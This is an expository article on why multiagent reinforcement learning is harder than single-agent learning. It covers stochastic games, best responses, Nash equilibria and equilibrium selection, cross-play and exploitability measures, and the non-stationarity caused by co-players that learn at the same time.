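# Why Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Is Harder Than Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Returns That Depend on Every Agent's Policy

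## From one learner to several: returns, policies and stochastic games

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. The standard setting has one agent, and everything else belongs to its environment, which responds to the agent's actions according to fixed rules, possibly with some randomness. Multiagent reinforcement learning studies several agents that act in the same environment, each with its own reward, and often all learning at once. Examples include robots that share a warehouse and programs that trade in the same market or play each other at a board game. The single-agent theory does not apply unchanged, because an agent's rewards now also depend on how the other agents behave.

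### One agent

The usual model of the single-agent problem is the Markov decision process. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function P(s'|s, a) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s', a reward function R(s, a, s'), and a probability distribution over initial states. At each step the agent observes the state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the process moves to the next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent normally knows which states and actions exist but has to discover P and R by experience.

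A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, with π(a|s) the probability of action a in state s. A policy of this form is stationary, since it depends on the current state and on nothing else, and it is deterministic if it puts all the probability in each state on one action. The agent's aim is a high return, the discounted sum of its rewards

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. One can read γ as a weight that makes later rewards count for less, or as the probability that the process continues after each step; the arithmetic is the same. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows that policy.

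*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses the example of a corridor with left, middle and right cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the agent always walks right, the value V of the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V = 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976. The left-hand cell is one successful step further away, and its value is about 0.857. The equation for a cell's value can include that same value and the values of other cells, so evaluating the policy means solving the equations together.

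So far this only says how good a given policy is. To ask for the best policy is a further step, and it could have gone wrong: one policy might have been better from some states and a second policy better from others, with nothing to choose between them. In a Markov decision process this never leaves the agent without an answer. With finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, some stationary deterministic policy does at least as well as every other policy from every state. Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, credits the theorem to David Blackwell and proves it in a few lines. Take any guess at the values of all the states, and improve it by the update

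new V(s) = the maximum over a of Σ P(s'|s, a) [R(s, a, s') + γV(s')],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s'. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, then after the update they differ by at most γd, because the guesses enter only through the term that γ multiplies. Repeated updates therefore pull all guesses towards one and the same set of values, which the update leaves unchanged. Now let the agent choose in each state an action that attains the maximum at those values. Its expected return from every state is then exactly the value of that state, and no other rule earns more, not even one that randomises or remembers the entire past.

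Because of this theorem, "find the best policy" fully specifies the task for a single agent. The proof uses the same P and R at every update.

### Several agents

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the stochastic game, which replaces the Markov decision process when there are several decision makers. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's games had two players with opposed interests and a positive chance of stopping at every step, as the entry *Stochastic game* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics records. That chance of stopping acts as a discount factor. Four decades later, Littman (1994) brought the model to reinforcement learning in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using its other common name, the Markov game. Littman called the Markov decision process "solipsistic"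 because other agents can appear in it only as parts of the environment, and so only with fixed behaviour.

A stochastic game has a set of states and a discount factor, as before, and n agents. Each agent i has its own set of actions and its own reward function R^i. In every step, all agents observe the state and choose their actions simultaneously, and the next state depends on the combination of actions. A stochastic game thus replaces the single action and reward of a Markov decision process with a list of actions and a list of rewards.

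Some notation will be useful throughout. The superscript i marks whatever belongs to the agent under discussion, and −i marks whatever belongs to all the others, its co-players, whether they are rivals or partners. So π^i is the agent's policy, π^-i the policies of its co-players, and the two together form the joint policy. The expected return of agent i is

J^i(π^i, π^-i) = the expected value of r^i₀ + γr^i₁ + γ²r^i₂ + …

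The second argument matters in two ways. The co-players' actions can directly affect agent i's reward, as when two firms set prices in the same market. They can also change the state, and so the situations agent i faces later, even when they don't affect its current reward.

Both simpler models are special cases of the stochastic game. If there is only one agent, π^-i disappears and the game is a Markov decision process. If there is only one state, the agents face the same payoff table every round, so the game is a repeated game. As Garrido-Merchán points out, a policy that depends only on the state is then one fixed set of probabilities, so an agent cannot respond to what its co-player did in the last round. Treating the history of play as the state allows such responses and loses no information, but with two agents and two actions each, there are 4 possible histories after one round and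 about a million after ten. Policies that use only a little of the history, such as the co-player's last move, keep the state small.

### Payoffs and two running games

How the agents' rewards relate to each other affects nearly everything that follows. In a zero-sum game, the agents' rewards always add to zero, so with two agents, one gains exactly what the other loses. In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same reward. In a general-sum game, the rewards can be related in any way. Most situations in which the agents have different owners or purposes are general-sum games.

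Two small games serve as examples from here on, with the same payoffs throughout. The prisoner's dilemma is a general-sum game in which each agent either cooperates or defects. Each cell of the table lists the agent's payoff first and the co-player's second.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game in which the agent and its co-player each show one side of a coin. The agent wins if the sides match, and the co-player wins if they differ.

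| | Co-player shows heads | Co-player shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Agent shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Agents can play either game once or repeat it indefinitely. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, two agents that always cooperate each get a return of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, and two that always defect each get 10.

A single round of the prisoner's dilemma shows how J^i depends on its second argument. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability one half. Its expected payoff is 1.375 against a co-player that cooperates a quarter of the time, and 3.125 against one that cooperates three quarters of the time. Each number is therefore the value of a pair of policies, not of the agent's policy alone.

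### When the co-players stay fixed

There is one situation in which agent i can forget that it is in a game. Suppose that every co-player keeps to a fixed policy, and that these policies depend only on the current state. Agent i is in state s and considers an action a^i. It cannot see what the others are about to do, but the probability that they choose the particular combination of actions a^-i is π^-i(a^-i|s), the product of their separate probabilities. Averaging the transition function over all these combinations gives

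P^i(s'|s, a^i) = Σ π^-i(a^-i|s) P(s'|s, a^i, a^-i),

where the sum runs over every a^-i. The same average, applied to agent i's reward, gives an expected reward for each state and each of agent i's own actions. The new transition probabilities add up to one, and they depend on nothing except s and a^i. Together with the averaged reward they therefore make up an ordinary Markov decision process, in which agent i is the only agent. Blackwell's theorem applies to it, and so does every single-agent learning method.

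The reduction is exact, but P^i contains π^-i. The transition probabilities that agent i faces therefore depend on both the physics of the environment and the other agents' policies, and agent i may not be able to separate the two from experience alone. In the corridor above, a step failed one time in five. Suppose instead that the floor is sound and a second agent blocks one step in five. The first agent's transition probabilities are the same as before, and so is the value of the middle cell, about 0.976. If the second agent changes its policy and blocks half of all steps, the value falls to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.909, even though the corridor itself is unchanged.

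Co-players with a memory fit the same scheme as long as the memory becomes part of the state. The best-known case is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and then copies the other side's last move. An agent facing tit-for-tat needs to track only the co-player's next move, which is the same as the agent's own last move. That leaves a Markov decision process with two states, which Garrido-Merchán solves for γ = 0.6. The best action is to defect when the co-player is about to cooperate and to cooperate when it is about to defect, which restores its cooperation in the following round. The agent therefore alternates, for a return of 7.81, against 7.5 for constant cooperation and 6.5 for constant defection. With γ = 0.8, constant cooperation is best, earning 15 against 13.9 for alternation and 9 for constant defection. Cooperation here is the solution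 to a single-agent problem in which the co-player's policy determines how the state changes.

If agent i cannot observe what its co-players remember, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent must infer part of the state from what it has seen. This is harder to solve, but it is still a single-agent problem. A co-player that is learning breaks the reduction more seriously, because π^-i changes during training and P^i changes with it.

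### Best responses, equilibria and naive learners

The optimal policy of the reduced problem is a best response, meaning a policy π^i that maximizes J^i(π^i, π^-i) given the co-players' policies π^-i. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, if the co-player cooperates with probability q, cooperation earns 3q and defection earns 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defection earns 1 + q more, so it is the best response whatever q is. In matching pennies, where q is now the probability that the co-player shows heads, heads earns 2q − 1 and tails earns 1 − 2q. Heads is the best response if q is above one half and tails if q is below it, so no single policy is best against every co-player. If q is exactly one half, every policy of the agent earns 0.

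A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others, so no agent can raise its own return by changing its policy alone. With one agent, the definition reduces to an optimal policy. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Both agents would do better if they both cooperated, but either could then raise its return from 3 to 5 by defecting. In matching pennies, no pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium, because the losing agent could win by switching to the other side of the coin. The only equilibrium is for both agents to choose heads with probability one half. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if the agents may randomise. Garrido-Merchán credits Fink and Takahashi with the corresponding 1964 result for discounted stochastic games, in which policies that depend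 only on the state are enough.

Best response and equilibrium are conditions on policies, and neither specifies how an agent would come to satisfy them. The simplest approach is to apply a single-agent method. An agent that does this is called a naive learner, or independent learner, and it improves its own return as if its co-players' policies were fixed. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, sort learning algorithms into five groups by how they deal with changes in the other agents' behaviour. The least sophisticated group, labelled "ignore", consists of naive learners, which treat such changes as random fluctuation in a stable environment. This does no harm if the co-players are fixed, because the learner is then solving the Markov decision process derived above. In matching pennies, a naive learner shifts towards heads after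 seeing heads in six rounds out of ten, whether its co-player is a biased coin or another learner about to switch to tails.

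## Why "maximise your own return" is an incomplete instruction

A naive learner assumes that its co-players' policies are fixed, which gives it an ordinary single-agent problem. Without that assumption, the instruction to maximise J^i does not determine a policy. For every π^-i there is a highest attainable return,

V^i(π^-i) = the maximum over π^i of J^i(π^i, π^-i),

and a set of best responses that attain it. Both are functions of π^-i. An agent that has to settle on a policy before it knows its co-players' policies would need one that is a best response to all of them, and usually there is none.

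Two simple policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9 are enough to show this. It helps to multiply all returns by 1 − γ = 0.1, which puts them on the same scale as the payoffs of a single round, so that constant mutual cooperation is worth 3 and constant mutual defection 1. Two agents that play tit-for-tat cooperate forever and earn 3 each. An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a return of 0.1 × (5 + 9) = 1.4. Tit-for-tat against a co-player that always defects gets 0 in the first round and 1 afterwards, or 0.9. The agent's returns are therefore:

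| | Co-player plays tit-for-tat | Co-player always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays tit-for-tat** | 3 | 0.9 |
| **Agent always defects** | 1.4 | 1 |

Each policy is better in one column and worse in the other, and no third policy is optimal in both. Against a co-player that always defects, the agent earns 1 less whenever it cooperates, so an optimal policy must open with defection. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that opens with defection can earn at most 2.93, because it gets 5 in the first round, 0 in the next, when it cooperates and tit-for-tat defects, and 3 in every round after that. An optimal policy here must therefore open with cooperation. The agent chooses its first move before observing its co-player, so it cannot choose the right one in both cases.

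The wrong opening move lowers the return by at most 0.1 here, but against other co-players the loss can be much larger. Grim trigger is a policy that cooperates until the other side defects once and then defects forever. An agent that opens with defection against it earns 1.4 instead of 3. The reverse is also possible. Suppose a co-player starts by cooperating, then keeps cooperating forever if the agent's first move was to defect, and otherwise defects forever. Against that co-player, opening with defection leads to a return of 5 and opening with cooperation to at most 1.2. The agent finds out which of the two it has met only after it has made its opening move.

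The instruction is complete if one choice is dominant, meaning that it is a best response to everything the co-players might do. Defection is dominant in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so there "maximise your own return" means "defect". When the game is repeated, no strategy is dominant. Defection still earns a higher reward within any one round, but the agent's actions now also affect what its co-player does later, and always defecting is far from a best response to tit-for-tat.

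### Ways to complete the objective

The agent does not have a definite problem until something replaces π^-i, the other agents' unknown policies. The five common choices give different answers even in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The most direct way to complete the instruction is to fix the co-players' policies and compute a best response. This is right if the co-players are in fact fixed and the agent knows their policies or can practise against them. If they are not fixed, the result can be fragile. When γ is 0.9, unconditional cooperation is a best response to tit-for-tat because it earns the same 3 as tit-for-tat does, but it earns 0 against always-defect. *StratFormer* (2026) describes the same risk in games of hidden information such as poker, where a best response to a wrong model of the opponent can itself be easy to exploit.

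A cautious agent can instead maximise the return it is sure to get, which is the maximum over π^i of the minimum over π^-i of J^i(π^i, π^-i). In the repeated prisoner's dilemma this guaranteed return is 1. Always-defect secures it because defection always yields at least 1, and no policy can guarantee more because an agent can't get more than 1 against a co-player that always defects. But always-defect gets a return of only 1.4 against tit-for-tat. The criterion also doesn't single out always-defect. An agent that defects first and then copies its co-player's last move has the same guarantee, and it gets 2.63 against tit-for-tat.

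Worst-case reasoning assumes that the co-player tries to minimise the agent's return. This is accurate in a two-agent zero-sum game, where the worst-case policies are also the equilibrium policies. In matching pennies, the cautious agent shows heads half the time. It earns 0 on average against any co-player, including one that always shows heads, from which it could have won 1 in every round.

If the agent can assign a probability to each possible co-player, it can maximise its expected return over that distribution. For example, if the agent and its co-player each use one of the two policies in the table, the agent does better with tit-for-tat once the probability of meeting tit-for-tat exceeds 1/17. This completes the objective, but the agent needs a source for the probabilities. One practical substitute is to train it against a varied population of partners, though Chirra, Nakahashi and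 colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that it remains unclear how to build a population that covers the behaviour an agent will actually meet. The problem also becomes circular if the co-players choose their policies in the same way, because what they do then depends on what they expect the agent to do.

Equilibrium deals with the circularity by requiring every policy to be a best response to the others. It needs neither an adversary nor probabilities, but it assumes that every co-player will play its part in the same equilibrium. No agent can ensure this alone, since it chooses only its own policy. An equilibrium need not give anyone a high return, as mutual defection shows, and in large games it may be infeasible to compute. Albrecht and colleagues add that an equilibrium may not specify what the agents should do if a disturbance takes them into a situation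 that never arises in equilibrium play.

Finally, a designer who controls all the agents can give them a common reward, such as the sum of their original rewards. The joint policy then has a single return, and "maximise the return" is a complete instruction again. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two payoffs add up to 6 if both agents cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do, so both should cooperate. This removes the conflict of interest, but it isn't possible if the agents belong to different people. The designer must also decide what the common reward should be. Albrecht and colleagues define welfare as the sum of the agents' returns and fairness as their product. Returns of (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 3) all have a welfare of 6, but their fairness is 5, 8 and 9.

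### Teaching a co-player

An agent that treats its co-player as fixed can go wrong even when it has a dominant action. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) show this with a small game. The agent chooses the row and its co-player the column, and each cell lists the agent's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
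| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is dominant because it gives the agent 2 rather than 1 against Left, and 4 rather than 3 against Right. But the co-player's best response to Down is Left, so if the agent always plays Down, they end up at Down and Left, where the agent gets 2. If the agent always plays Up, a co-player that adapts will learn to play Right. The agent then gets 3, and the co-player gets 2 instead of 1.

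Suppose the co-player starts with Left and changes to Right after k rounds of Up. Compared with playing Down against Left, the agent loses 1 in each of those k rounds and gains 1 in every later round. Teaching the co-player in this way is worthwhile if γ^k is greater than one half, so with γ = 0.9 the co-player may take up to six rounds to learn. A naive learner will not discover this, because Down gives a higher payoff in any given round. A learner that follows the gradient of its own payoff drifts towards Down for the same reason. Shoham and colleagues conclude that with several agents "one cannot separate learning from teaching". The co-player learns from whatever the agent does to earn reward.

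The same point counts against regret, a popular measure of learning algorithms. Regret is the difference between what the best fixed policy would have earned, in hindsight, and what the learner earned. An agent that cooperates with tit-for-tat for ten rounds earns 30 (without discounting). Defecting against the same ten acts of cooperation would have earned 50, so the agent's regret is 20. But if the agent had actually defected in all ten rounds, it would have earned 14, because tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating after the first. The regret calculation holds the co-player's actions fixed, although they would have changed. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round vanishes in the long run, and Shoham and colleagues observe that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma this requires constant defection and rules out mutual tit-for-tat.

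### Which problem is the algorithm meant to solve?

Shoham and colleagues used these examples to support a broader complaint that researchers on multiagent learning often did not say what question they were trying to answer. In much of the work they reviewed, researchers proposed a learning rule, had two copies of it play each other, and tested whether play converged to an equilibrium of the single-round game. Shoham and colleagues questioned why there were two agents, why both used the same rule, and whether a failure to converge should concern anyone. They also noted that most of these results concerned the policies the agents reached, not the payoffs they received. Work on no-regret learning did start with a criterion of success, though they considered that criterion inadequate.

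Their remedy was to separate five agendas, each with its own measure of success.

| Agenda | Question | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Can a learning rule serve as an algorithm for finding equilibria or other properties of a game? | A quick or simple way to compute them |
| Descriptive | How do people, animals or organisations learn in each other's presence? | Agreement with observed behaviour |
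| Normative | Which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other? | No agent gains by switching to a different rule |
| Prescriptive, cooperative | How should a designer make several agents with a common reward learn? | A high joint return for little computation, communication and time |
| Prescriptive, non-cooperative | How should one agent learn, given the co-players it is likely to meet? | A high return for that agent |

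The last agenda is the closest to "maximise your own return", but its meaning is definite only once someone has specified the likely co-players. Powers and Shoham proposed a way to do this in 2005. Their criterion requires a nearly optimal return against a chosen class of target opponents, at least the worst-case guarantee (less a small margin) against everyone else, and a good result when the algorithm meets a copy of itself. This combines several of the completions described above, but someone must still choose the target opponents.

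Shoham and colleagues also warned against using equilibrium as the default answer, with rock-paper-scissors as their example. In the game's only equilibrium, each player picks all three options with equal probability. Players who do this never win rock-paper-scissors tournaments, because they do not exploit anyone's weaknesses. The winner of a 2005 championship in Toronto, which had 495 entrants, claimed to win by reading opponents' minds.

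In a published reply, *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, the computer scientist Stone (2007) argued that the five agendas were still too close to game theory. Stone worked on robot soccer, in which a player has ten teammates and eleven opponents and makes decisions ten times a second on incomplete information. Describing this as a stochastic game does little to help anyone build a good team, because there is no hope of finding an equilibrium. Stone also qualified the remark about teaching. An agent can learn without a teacher, but teaching requires a co-player that learns, and two teachers can get in each other's way. Stone's example was two "bullies" in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or stay on course. In the version that Albrecht and colleagues use, a driver who stays on course against one who swerves gets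 7 and the other gets 2, both get 6 if both swerve, and both get 0 if neither does. A driver who always stays on course can teach a learner to swerve and collect 7 each time, but two such drivers both get 0.

Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, replied that the descriptive agenda matters most to economists, especially the question of when play will come to look like an equilibrium. They saw little value in the normative agenda because it assumes that the learning rules begin in equilibrium with one another, which is what needs explaining. They also described a setting in which teaching does not matter. If a large population is paired off at random and anonymously in every round, an agent will probably not meet the same co-player again, or anyone influenced by that co-player, for a very long time. It therefore loses almost nothing by ignoring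 its effect on others, unless γ is extremely close to 1. On rock-paper-scissors, they argued that the test for equilibrium is whether any strategy would have earned more than the others on average against the whole field, not which strategy won the tournament.

They agreed with the central complaint that there had been a "rush to equilibrium" and that studying the convergence of arbitrary learning rules is pointless. The exchange therefore does not refute Shoham and colleagues' main point. In both Stone's soccer team and Fudenberg and Levine's anonymous population, the designer knows something about the co-players, and that knowledge determines what a good policy is.

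### Many equilibria

Even if everybody accepts equilibrium as the goal, the agents still face the problem of equilibrium selection, which is which of several equilibria they will end up in. The repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9 has at least two very different ones. If the co-player always defects, the agent can do no better than to always defect too, so mutual defection is an equilibrium, worth 1 to each. Mutual tit-for-tat is also an equilibrium, worth 3 to each, because an agent that departs from it by defecting earns at most 2.93 from that round on, as calculated above. With less patient agents, mutual tit-for-tat is no longer an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán shows that if γ is below 2/3, alternating between defection and cooperation earns more than 3. For a pair of grim triggers the threshold is lower, at 1/2, because the punishment for defection lasts forever instead of one round.

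Less equal arrangements are also stable. Suppose both agents cooperate in the first round. After that, the co-player keeps cooperating while the agent defects in every second round. If either departs from this schedule, both defect forever. The agent's return is 3.95 and the co-player's is 1.58. The co-player is worst off just before a round in which the agent is due to defect. Even then, its rescaled return from that point on is 1.42 if it keeps to the schedule and 1 if it doesn't, so it complies and the arrangement is an equilibrium.

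General results of this kind are called folk theorems. Garrido-Merchán gives the version that Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1986. It applies to the prisoner's dilemma when the agents see all past actions, share a source of random numbers and have a discount factor close enough to 1. Every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each agent more than 1 is then the result of some equilibrium. The agents follow a schedule that produces those averages, and the threat of permanent defection enforces it. For example, if the co-player receives 1.01, the agent can receive anything up to about 4.33. Knowing that two agents "reached an equilibrium" of the repeated prisoner's dilemma therefore tells us almost nothing about how they behave.

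The agents' memory also matters. A policy that ignores the past can sustain only mutual defection, while one bit of memory is enough for tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a reported rate of cooperation in such a game may be due as much to the agents' memory and discount factor as to the learning algorithm being tested.

Further criteria can narrow the choice. A joint policy is Pareto-optimal if no other joint policy makes one agent better off without making another worse off. Requiring Pareto optimality eliminates mutual defection but keeps both mutual tit-for-tat and the unequal schedule. Maximising welfare would favour tit-for-tat, whose returns total 6, against 5.53 for the unequal schedule. However, the agent that gets 3.95 under the unequal schedule has no reason of its own to accept that criterion.

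Agents can miss the best outcome even when they agree on what it is. In Stag Hunt, two hunters each get 4 if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 if the other hunts the stag and 2 if the other also hunts hares, while a lone stag hunter gets 0. Both prefer the equilibrium in which they both hunt the stag. But against a partner who chooses at random, hunting the stag earns 2 on average and hunting hares earns 2.5. The stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts it more than two thirds of the time. Learners that begin by acting more or less at random can therefore drift towards hares, as Albrecht and colleagues explain, and the more often one hunts hares, the more attractive hares become to the other.

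### Identical rewards

In Stag Hunt the hunters' payoffs differ in some outcomes, but the problem can remain even when both agents always receive the same reward. Claus and Boutilier (1998) showed this in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* with a game they called the climbing game. The agent chooses a0, a1 or a2, its co-player chooses b0, b1 or b2, and both receive the number in the table.

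| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **a1** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **a2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Anyone who could choose both actions would pick a0 and b0, for a payoff of 11. Suppose instead that two separate learners start by trying actions at random. Against a random co-player, a0 earns −6.3 on average, a1 earns −7.7 and a2 earns 3.7. For the co-player, b0 earns −6.3, b1 earns −5.7 and b2 earns 1.7. The learners therefore come to prefer a2 and b2, which together pay 5. While the agent plays a2, the co-player can get 6 by moving to b1, and the agent can then get 7 by moving to a1. From there, neither can improve the payoff by switching alone. If only the agent tries a0, the payoff falls from 7 to −30, and the same happens if only the co-player tries b0. They can reach 11 only by both switching in the same round, and neither has any evidence that the other is about to switch.

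Observing the other player's actions does not necessarily help an agent coordinate. Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with joint-action learners, which observe those actions and estimate the value of every combination. In a simple coordination game, the joint-action learners did only slightly better. They may know that some combination is excellent, but each must still choose its own action based on what it expects the other to do. Claus and Boutilier also found that in games with several equilibria, the learners were not guaranteed to settle on the best one, although more optimistic exploration made this more likely.

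Even when all the equilibria are equally good, the agents have to pick the same one. In a simple coordination game, one agent chooses a0 or a1 and the other chooses b0 or b1. Both get 10 if they choose a0 and b0 or a1 and b1, and 0 otherwise. Every pair of independent learners soon coordinated, reaching each of the two solutions in about half of the trials. But if an agent from one trial were matched with a co-player from another, their conventions would differ about half the time, and their average payoff would be about 5.

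### What a score measures

For these reasons, a score in a game with several agents describes a combination of policies. A published result is hard to interpret if you don't know which co-players were used. Researchers have two standard ways of testing a policy against co-players it didn't train with.

Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines it for two-agent games with a common reward. Each training run produces a first agent and a second agent. Swapping the second agents of two runs gives two mixed pairs, and the cross-play score is the average of their returns. The self-play score is the return of two agents from the same run. If self-play scores are much higher than cross-play scores, the agents have come to rely on arbitrary conventions.

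Chirra and colleagues compare results for Overcooked V2, a benchmark in which agents prepare and deliver meals together. In one kitchen layout, agents trained by self-play scored an average of 154 with the partner from their own run, but −55 with partners from other runs (cross-play). The self-play score alone would have made the training look successful. Chirra and colleagues also gave the task to coding agents, language models that write and revise programs. They asked for policies that would cooperate with unknown partners, but the coding agents could test their drafts only in self-play. Policies from separate runs with GPT-6 Astra scored 138 in self-play, a little below the conventional agents, and 137 in cross-play, far above them. Programs from different model families also worked together, so the cooperation didn't depend on the same model having written both programs.

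The two scores often differ, but not always. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that simulated drivers from five independent training runs did about as well with each other as with partners from their own run. A good cross-play score does not guarantee success with every partner, however, because runs of the same program may share habits that other people's agents lack. Wolski and colleagues tested for this effect by varying the details of one training method in a cooperative card game called Yokai. Agents from different versions of the program scored 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for separate runs of the same version, a difference well within the margin of error. This result is reassuring, but they tested only this method and this game.

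Exploitability asks how much a co-player could gain by knowing the policy and choosing the best response to it. In a two-agent zero-sum game, it is the best response's expected payoff minus what that side would get in equilibrium. An agent that shows heads 60% of the time in matching pennies has an exploitability of 0.2, because a co-player that always shows tails wins 0.2 per round on average, and would win nothing in equilibrium. For a joint policy in any game, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the average over the agents of

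max over π'^i of J^i(π'^i, π^-i) − J^i(π^i, π^-i),

which is what each agent could gain by changing its policy alone. This is zero exactly when the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed exploitability exactly for five large games. In most games of that size or larger, researchers instead freeze the policy and train a new agent to beat it. The win rate of this exploiter gives only a lower bound, because a better exploiter might win more.

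Results between two agents can say little about how exploitable they are. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, studied the card game Legends of Code and Magic. ByteRL, the reigning champion program, chooses its moves with a neural network and does not look ahead. Rubin's program searches through possible turns before it moves, and one version won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL, so the two were practically equal. Rubin then trained exploiters. The one trained against ByteRL ended up winning 90.1% of its games, and the one trained against a version of the search program won 61.9%. (The search program was told its opponent's deck in this test but not in the head-to-head games, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

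Ratings from a whole tournament have the same weakness, because an agent's average result depends on who else is in the tournament. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained agents by several methods to play competitive Pokémon battles. When each agent had one team to master, the agent trained by fictitious play beat a second agent by 83 games to 17, the second beat a third by 83 to 17, and the third beat the first by 62 to 38. No ranking can represent this cycle. The second agent had the highest rating and won games against a human player who had qualified for the world championships, but an agent trained specifically to beat it won almost every time.

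Low exploitability is most informative in two-agent zero-sum games, where it means that no co-player can push the agent's return far below its equilibrium value. In other games, it does not resolve which equilibrium to select. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, mutual defection and mutual tit-for-tat both have zero exploitability, but the return from mutual tit-for-tat is three times as high.

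## What happens when all agents learn at once

A score such as exploitability describes one joint policy at one moment. During training the joint policy keeps changing, so an agent's return can change even if the agent does nothing differently. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, write the mechanism in one line. Agent i keeps π^i, a co-player makes its k-th update, and in general

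J^i(π^i, π^-i_k) ≠ J^i(π^i, π^-i_{k+1}).

Suppose an agent and its co-player each show heads 60% of the time in matching pennies. The agent wins 1 when the coins match and loses 1 when they don't, so it earns 0.04 per round on average. The co-player learns from its losses and cuts its share of heads to 20%. The agent now loses 0.12 per round on average, although neither its policy nor the rules have changed. Its best response has also changed, from heads to tails.

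This change in an agent's effective environment is called non-stationarity. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that it is also called the moving target problem. Each time a co-player updates its policy, agent i has a new Markov decision process to solve.

### Estimates and data that go out of date

Many learning algorithms work by estimating values from experience. Q-learning, a standard example, keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state and action, which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it moves that number part of the way towards what the agent has just observed:

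new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum runs over the next actions a' and the learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. In a Markov decision process the estimates converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate. The proof uses the fact behind Blackwell's theorem, that every update pulls the estimates towards the same set of values. When the co-players are learning, that set of values moves. Garrido-Merchán concludes that one should not expect the estimates to converge even with unlimited data.

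Matching pennies shows how value estimates lag behind a change in the co-player's policy. Suppose the co-player has long shown heads 80% of the time, and the agent correctly values heads at 0.6. The co-player then switches to 20%, and the true value becomes −0.6. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the agent's estimate will on average turn negative after seven more plays of heads. With α at 0.01, it takes 69. If the agent has already played heads 1,000 times and weights all its results equally, which amounts to a learning rate of 1/n on the n-th play, it needs another 1,000. The convergence proof requires a shrinking rate, but an agent that uses one adapts more and more slowly to changes in the co-player's policy. A constant rate lets the agent adapt faster, but its estimate never stops fluctuating, even if the co-player's policy stops changing.

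The algorithm can still succeed without the proof. Claus and Boutilier's independent learners had no such guarantee, yet every pair soon coordinated in the simple coordination game.

Stored data causes a further problem. Learners that use neural networks often keep a replay memory of past steps and train on random samples from it, which steadies training and lets them reuse each experience. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains why this backfires with several learners. Independent Q-learners can do well without replay if each gradually tracks the others' policies, but replay keeps training them on obsolete experience. Earlier researchers had either kept only a short, recent memory or switched replay off. In the example above, suppose half the stored rounds come from before the co-player's switch and half from after. Heads then appears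 to be worth 0, as it would be against a fair coin, even though the co-player never played like one.

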